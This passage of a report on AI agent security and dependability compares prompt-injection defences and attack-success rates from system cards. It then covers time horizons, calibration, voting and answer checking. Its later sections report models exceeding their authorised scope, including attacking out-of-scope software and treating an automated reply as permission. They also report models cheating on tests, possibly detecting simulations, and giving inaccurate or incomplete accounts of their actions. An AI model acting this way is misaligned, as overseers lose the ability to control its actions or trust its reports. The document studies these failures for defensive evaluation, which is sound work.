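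Those results don't show that the sanitiser is as secure as CaMeL. The sanitiser is itself a language model that reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to fool it too. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. On another benchmark, 16.3% of attacks got past the sanitiser, though they say some of these involved harmless actions. The re-tests by Nasr and colleagues also give reason to distrust a result of zero successful attacks when nobody has tested the defence with attacks designed for it.

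Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a filter that removes unnecessary private information from what the agent sends to a tool. With the filter, attacks still succeeded 18.2% of the time, and the agent completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks. The filter sometimes removed details needed for the task.

The four approaches combine human design and learning in different ways:

| Safeguard | What people design | What the models learn | What more computation can improve |
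|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The split between models, the interpreter and the rules | Planning and reading | Completed tasks, but not the guarantee |
| ASIDE | The rotation and the labels for data | How to treat rotated text | Unknown beyond 13 billion parameters |
| Ranked instructions | The order of priority | Applying it when instructions conflict | Resistance to more varied attacks |
| Screening | What to block or remove | Recognising it | Probably detection, through larger models and more examples |

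Companies can use several safeguards at once. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft marks untrusted text, screens it with a product called Prompt Shields, and has developed FIDES, which controls data flow much as CaMeL does.

### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a company's report on its safety tests of a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI both use attacks that Gray Swan collected and report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures.

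| Model | Success within 15 attempts, Anthropic's card | Success within 15 attempts, OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |

Each company's newest model in the table is clearly better than its predecessor. The two columns aren't comparable, since Sol's rate is 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, so we can't tell how far apart Opus 5 and Astra are from their rates of 2.0% and 8.5%.

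The kind of task matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If those attempts had been independent, that chance would have reached 98% after only 20. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and the earlier calculations that assume independence overestimate how much repeated attempts help an attacker in tests like this one.

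Resistance to attacks has improved most in agents that use a web browser. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, without added safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That result is impressive, but Anthropic chose the attacks, and a test of this size can't rule out that 2% of similar scenarios are vulnerable.

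OpenAI's results are harder to compare across model generations. VentureBeat notes that the GPT-5.5 system card covers only tests of known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models do so well on it.

For Google's models, the evidence is older and less detailed. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family so far. In an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers broke through Opus 4.5 within ten attempts in 33.6% of cases. They succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with rates as high as 92%. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect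 prompt injection can't be solved once and then left alone.

### Size, safety training or added safeguards

The effect of added safeguards is the easiest to isolate, because a company can test the same model with and without them. That effect can vary widely between settings. Safeguards lowered the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

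OpenAI credits adversarial training with GPT-Red for Astra's improvement, which is plausible because the training targets this weakness. But Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in other ways too, and the card includes no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without GPT-Red. OpenAI ran the Gray Swan test on a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so the safeguards may account for some of the drop from 27.0% to 8.5%.

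Evidence about model size is weaker still. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own test of hidden instructions on three versions of GPT-5.6. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order was reversed in Anthropic's Gray Swan results, where Sol was the most robust. Even if capability is a fair guide to size here, the two tests give conflicting results on whether size helps.

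To separate the three causes, a company would have to train a small and a large model, each with and without the attacks, then test every version with its safeguards on and off. Until a company publishes such a test, the falling rates show that newer products are harder to attack, but not how much of the improvement would have come from size alone.

### Whether permissions repeat the mistake Sutton describes

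CaMeL looks like an example of what Sutton warned against. People decided how to divide the work, wrote the interpreter and have to write the rules. The design reduces the number of tasks completed, and GPT-5.5 without CaMeL matched its score in the multi-agent test. Sutton's history suggests that learned resistance will eventually make such a system unnecessary.

But permissions differ from the knowledge in Sutton's examples. Researchers there built in beliefs about how the world works, such as how people produce speech or what makes a chess position strong. Whether an assistant may send contracts to an outside lawyer without asking depends on what its owner wants. Two owners with identical emails could decide differently, so no amount of email data can determine the answer. Similarly, Go programs learned how to win from their own games, but people still gave them the rules that define winning.

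A capable model could often guess the owner's wishes from past behaviour, but a correct guess isn't permission. An attacker who can email the owner can also tamper with the evidence behind the guess.

This is a reason to keep the rules, but not every part of CaMeL. Its division into two models is an engineering choice about how to enforce the rules, and a better method could replace it. Garby and colleagues argue against fixing this division in the architecture, and instead let each program decide when to isolate a conversation. CaMeL also reduces task completion less with GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, which suggests that it benefits from better models rather than becoming obsolete as computation grows.

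Critics of fixed rules reasonably object that the rules limit what an agent can do. If the owner says "deal with whatever Julia needs", the right plan depends on an email that the planning model can't read. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. That limit is reasonable for a refund agent, but people want a general assistant mainly because it can handle arbitrary tasks.

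Someone also has to write the rules for each use. Peters-Gill and colleagues left such rules out of their tests, partly because there were many possible choices and the results would have depended on them. A company with hundreds of tools would have to make those choices and keep them up to date. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions into three groups, where harmless reading is allowed, changes to the user's own files need confirmation, and anything irreversible or externally visible needs strict approval. This reduces the number of decisions, but people who see too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them.

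Training can also reduce the need for written rules. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks that made unintended actions likely, such as unauthorised purchases. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a written policy on when to ask the user first cut the rate of unintended actions from 18.8% to 8.0%. The same policy cut Astra's rate only from 3.4% to 3.0%, probably because training had already made Astra careful with these actions. But OpenAI decided what counted as careful, so an owner who wants something different still has to specify it, and a model can misapply a policy given only in a prompt.

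Enforcing a few limits in software is worthwhile even for a very capable agent, especially limits on payments, deletions and messages to strangers. A 100-dollar refund limit takes one line of code and stays in force when the company installs a new model. It caps the loss from each fraudulent refund, including refunds obtained through attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

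## Dependability in ordinary use

A refund limit also caps the loss when an agent makes a mistake with no attacker involved. More capable models make fewer mistakes on average, but a dependable agent must also finish long tasks, give the same result when a task is repeated, indicate when it can't answer reliably, and do only what its owner asked. These qualities have improved more slowly and less evenly than accuracy.

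### How small errors add up

An agent completes an $n$-step task with probability $p^n$ if each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and one failed step ruins the task.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point in a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on a task that needs 100 correct steps from 37% to 90%. A model can therefore answer almost every short question correctly and still fail most long tasks.

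The calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice their mistakes. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of those errors does as well as one that gets 0.1% wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes models' ability to complete longer tasks mainly to their being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

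Some recent models have completed very long tasks without a fatal mistake. The UK AI Security Institute asked models to take control of a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. With a 10% chance of an unrecoverable mistake each hour, only about 1% of runs that long would succeed.

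The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error made it easier to reach. Still, the result is a good example of more capable models consistently completing one long task that less capable models always failed.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how their success rate falls as tasks get longer. It runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths at which this curve predicts 50% and 80% success, called the 50% and 80% time horizons. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task.

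| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older task suite | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 06 min |

Mythos Preview, the newer model, has longer 50% and 80% horizons than Opus 4.5. Its 80% horizon is about seven times as long, although the two models took different versions of the test. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is nearly 11 times its 80% horizon. The same ratio is unknown for Mythos Preview because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and gives only a lower limit for the model's 50% horizon. The figures therefore can't show whether the gap between the two horizons is closing.

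If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be only about three times the 80% one:

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8}\approx 3.1$$

The much larger ratio for Opus 4.5 suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for the model. METR saw this directly with GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

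Many businesses need a success rate well above 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extending the usual logistic curve for Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. The curve probably isn't accurate that far out, but a 50% horizon of several hours is a poor guide to which tasks a model can do almost every time.

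Newer models are also harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

METR reached the same conclusion in its November 2026 update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than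 on coding.

### Success on a company's own work

Companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' real tasks, and the rates are much lower. The article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in the autumn. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

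These figures also show that length isn't the main difficulty. If each hour carried the same risk of failure, doubling a task's length would square its success rate, and 46% would fall to 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. The kind of work matters a great deal. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so the trend may reflect changes in the tasks as well as in the models.

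In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Naam calculates that forecasts based on METR's benchmark are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

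Part of that gap comes from how the two sources count time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for a factor of ten would still leave the forecasts three to four times too high. The rest of the gap may arise because METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and employees' requests often have neither.

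### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested reliability separately from accuracy, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They divided reliability into four parts and measured them with 12 metrics:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
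- Robustness, in their narrower sense, is whether an agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded requests.
- Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways and made tools fail with 20% probability.

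Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, much less than accuracy did. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Consistency was the weakest area. Two common ways of scoring repeated attempts show how much this matters. One, called pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and the other, pass^k, requires all of them to succeed. For an agent with a 60% chance on each of five independent attempts, they give

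$$1-0.4^5\approx 99\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6^5\approx 8\%$$

A developer who can pick the best of five drafts gets close to the first figure, but a customer-service department that handles the same request five times needs the second.

Most models handled tool failures and changed data formats well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the request. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rate, improved noticeably. But an agent that reports 70% confidence in everything and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its owner still can't tell which results to check. Confidence scores separated successes from failures better than before in customer service but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

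Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The scoring may also contribute, because a model can score lower on consistency when it starts to solve tasks it used to fail. By the formula given in the opening section, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.64. If it improves to 50%, the score falls to zero, and at 90% it is back to 0.64.

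The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and compares released models that differ in much more than size. Faulty tests can also make a model look unreliable. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and predictability improved for almost every agent when the researchers left those tasks out.

### Guessing instead of declining to answer

An AI system that indicates when it can't do a task is easier to work with than one that doesn't. In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* that early models in several families often avoided questions, while larger models with more training to follow instructions avoided fewer and gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People checking the answers frequently missed the errors on difficult questions. The larger models still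 made mistakes on easy questions, so users couldn't find a level of difficulty at which it was safe to stop checking.

Developers had both enlarged these models and trained them differently, so the trend doesn't show that size caused the problem. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which they describe as anecdotal, show that the problem persisted in that generation but not how common it was. The calibration results for models released in 2026 suggest some improvement, though not enough for users to rely on a model to identify its own failures.

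Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute hallucinations to the way developers train and score models. Some errors arise in the first stage of training, when a model can't distinguish certain false statements from facts. The errors then persist because most tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right will score higher on average by guessing.

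A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than 75%. Below that, it does better to decline. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for made-up answers. If they are right, more computation spent on the same objective could make models better at guessing without making them more willing to admit uncertainty.

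### Staying within the assigned task

A model can also become more persistent than its owner wants. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but worse at staying within the limits users had set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside services when doing so could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

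The UK AI Security Institute found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra before its release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside a security test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

All of this happened in a simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked others. The institute's main reservation is that Astra may have detected the simulation and behaved differently as a result.

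The rates also depend on both willingness and ability, because a weaker model may try to exceed its scope but fail to complete the attack. Greater skill could therefore explain some of the difference between Astra and its predecessors.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both results can be correct for their own tasks and instructions, so a buyer shouldn't treat either as the model's general rate of exceeding its scope.

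Other evidence doesn't show dependability declining steadily as capability rises either. In July 2026, the institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on security exercises with explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of rule-breaking from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between rule-breaking and capability, and said that training, including alignment training, substantially influenced how often models broke rules. In Rabanser and colleagues' customer-service tests, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules.

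Unclear instructions may cause some failures. In another of the institute's tests, an agent took two unauthorised actions outside the simulated network. OpenAI says the institute had given its agents internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, and that the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. The reporting problem persists in newer models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card as saying that the two models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

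### Asking several times and voting

One way to buy reliability with computation is to run a model several times and take the most common answer. If three answers are independent and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right with probability

$$0.9^3+3\times0.9^2\times0.1=97.2\%$$

Majority voting lowers accuracy when a model is usually wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of three independent answers is right 35% of the time.

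The bigger problem is that runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If all three runs are wrong on the same 10% of questions, the vote is still right only 90% of the time. Shared errors matter even more over many steps. The next table shows their effect on the earlier agent with 99% success per step, now with three runs voting at each step. Some of each run's errors are shared by all three runs, and the rest are independent.

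| Share of errors common to all three runs | Success per step after voting | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97% | 97% |
| One tenth | 99.88% | 88% |
| Half | 99.49% | 60% |
| All | 99% | 37% |

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that shared errors are common. GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its overall success rate is 50%, and taking a majority vote across attempts does not change that. Even if someone could recognise every correct attempt, ten attempts per task would raise the rate only to about 67%, because GPT-5 would still fail the third it never solves. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50% chance of success, the same ten attempts would solve 99.9% of the tasks.

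Using different models, or giving one model different information, might make the errors less alike, but models trained on similar data could still make many of the same errors. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, which is easy for a decision to approve or deny a refund but harder for a long report. The vote has to happen before the agent acts, because a later vote can't undo a payment.

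### Checking the answer

A good check can pick out one correct attempt among many wrong ones, which voting can't do. In Ganguli and colleagues' early study of human attackers, the version that generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful one was the hardest to attack overall, though often because it chose evasive replies.

More attempts don't make up for a check that accepts wrong answers. If each attempt produces a correct answer with probability $s$ and a wrong one that passes the check with probability $f$, and the check accepts every correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

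$$\frac{s}{s+f}$$

If 30% of attempts are correct and pass the test ($s=30\%$), and 5% are wrong but pass anyway ($f=5\%$), about 86% of accepted answers are correct. On a harder task with $s=1\%$ and the same $f$, only 17% are. Extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol is relevant because a model that exploits flaws in a test raises $f$.

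Asking a model to check itself isn't enough. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models about prohibited actions they had taken, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder. A second model may be a better checker, but not yet for every task. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports.

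Human review works best when people can check an answer faster than they could produce it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable working alone. For some actions, ordinary software can do the checking. Before a refund agent pays, a program can compare the amount with the original order and confirm that nobody has already refunded it. That check doesn't share the model's errors, and it takes almost no compute to run every time.
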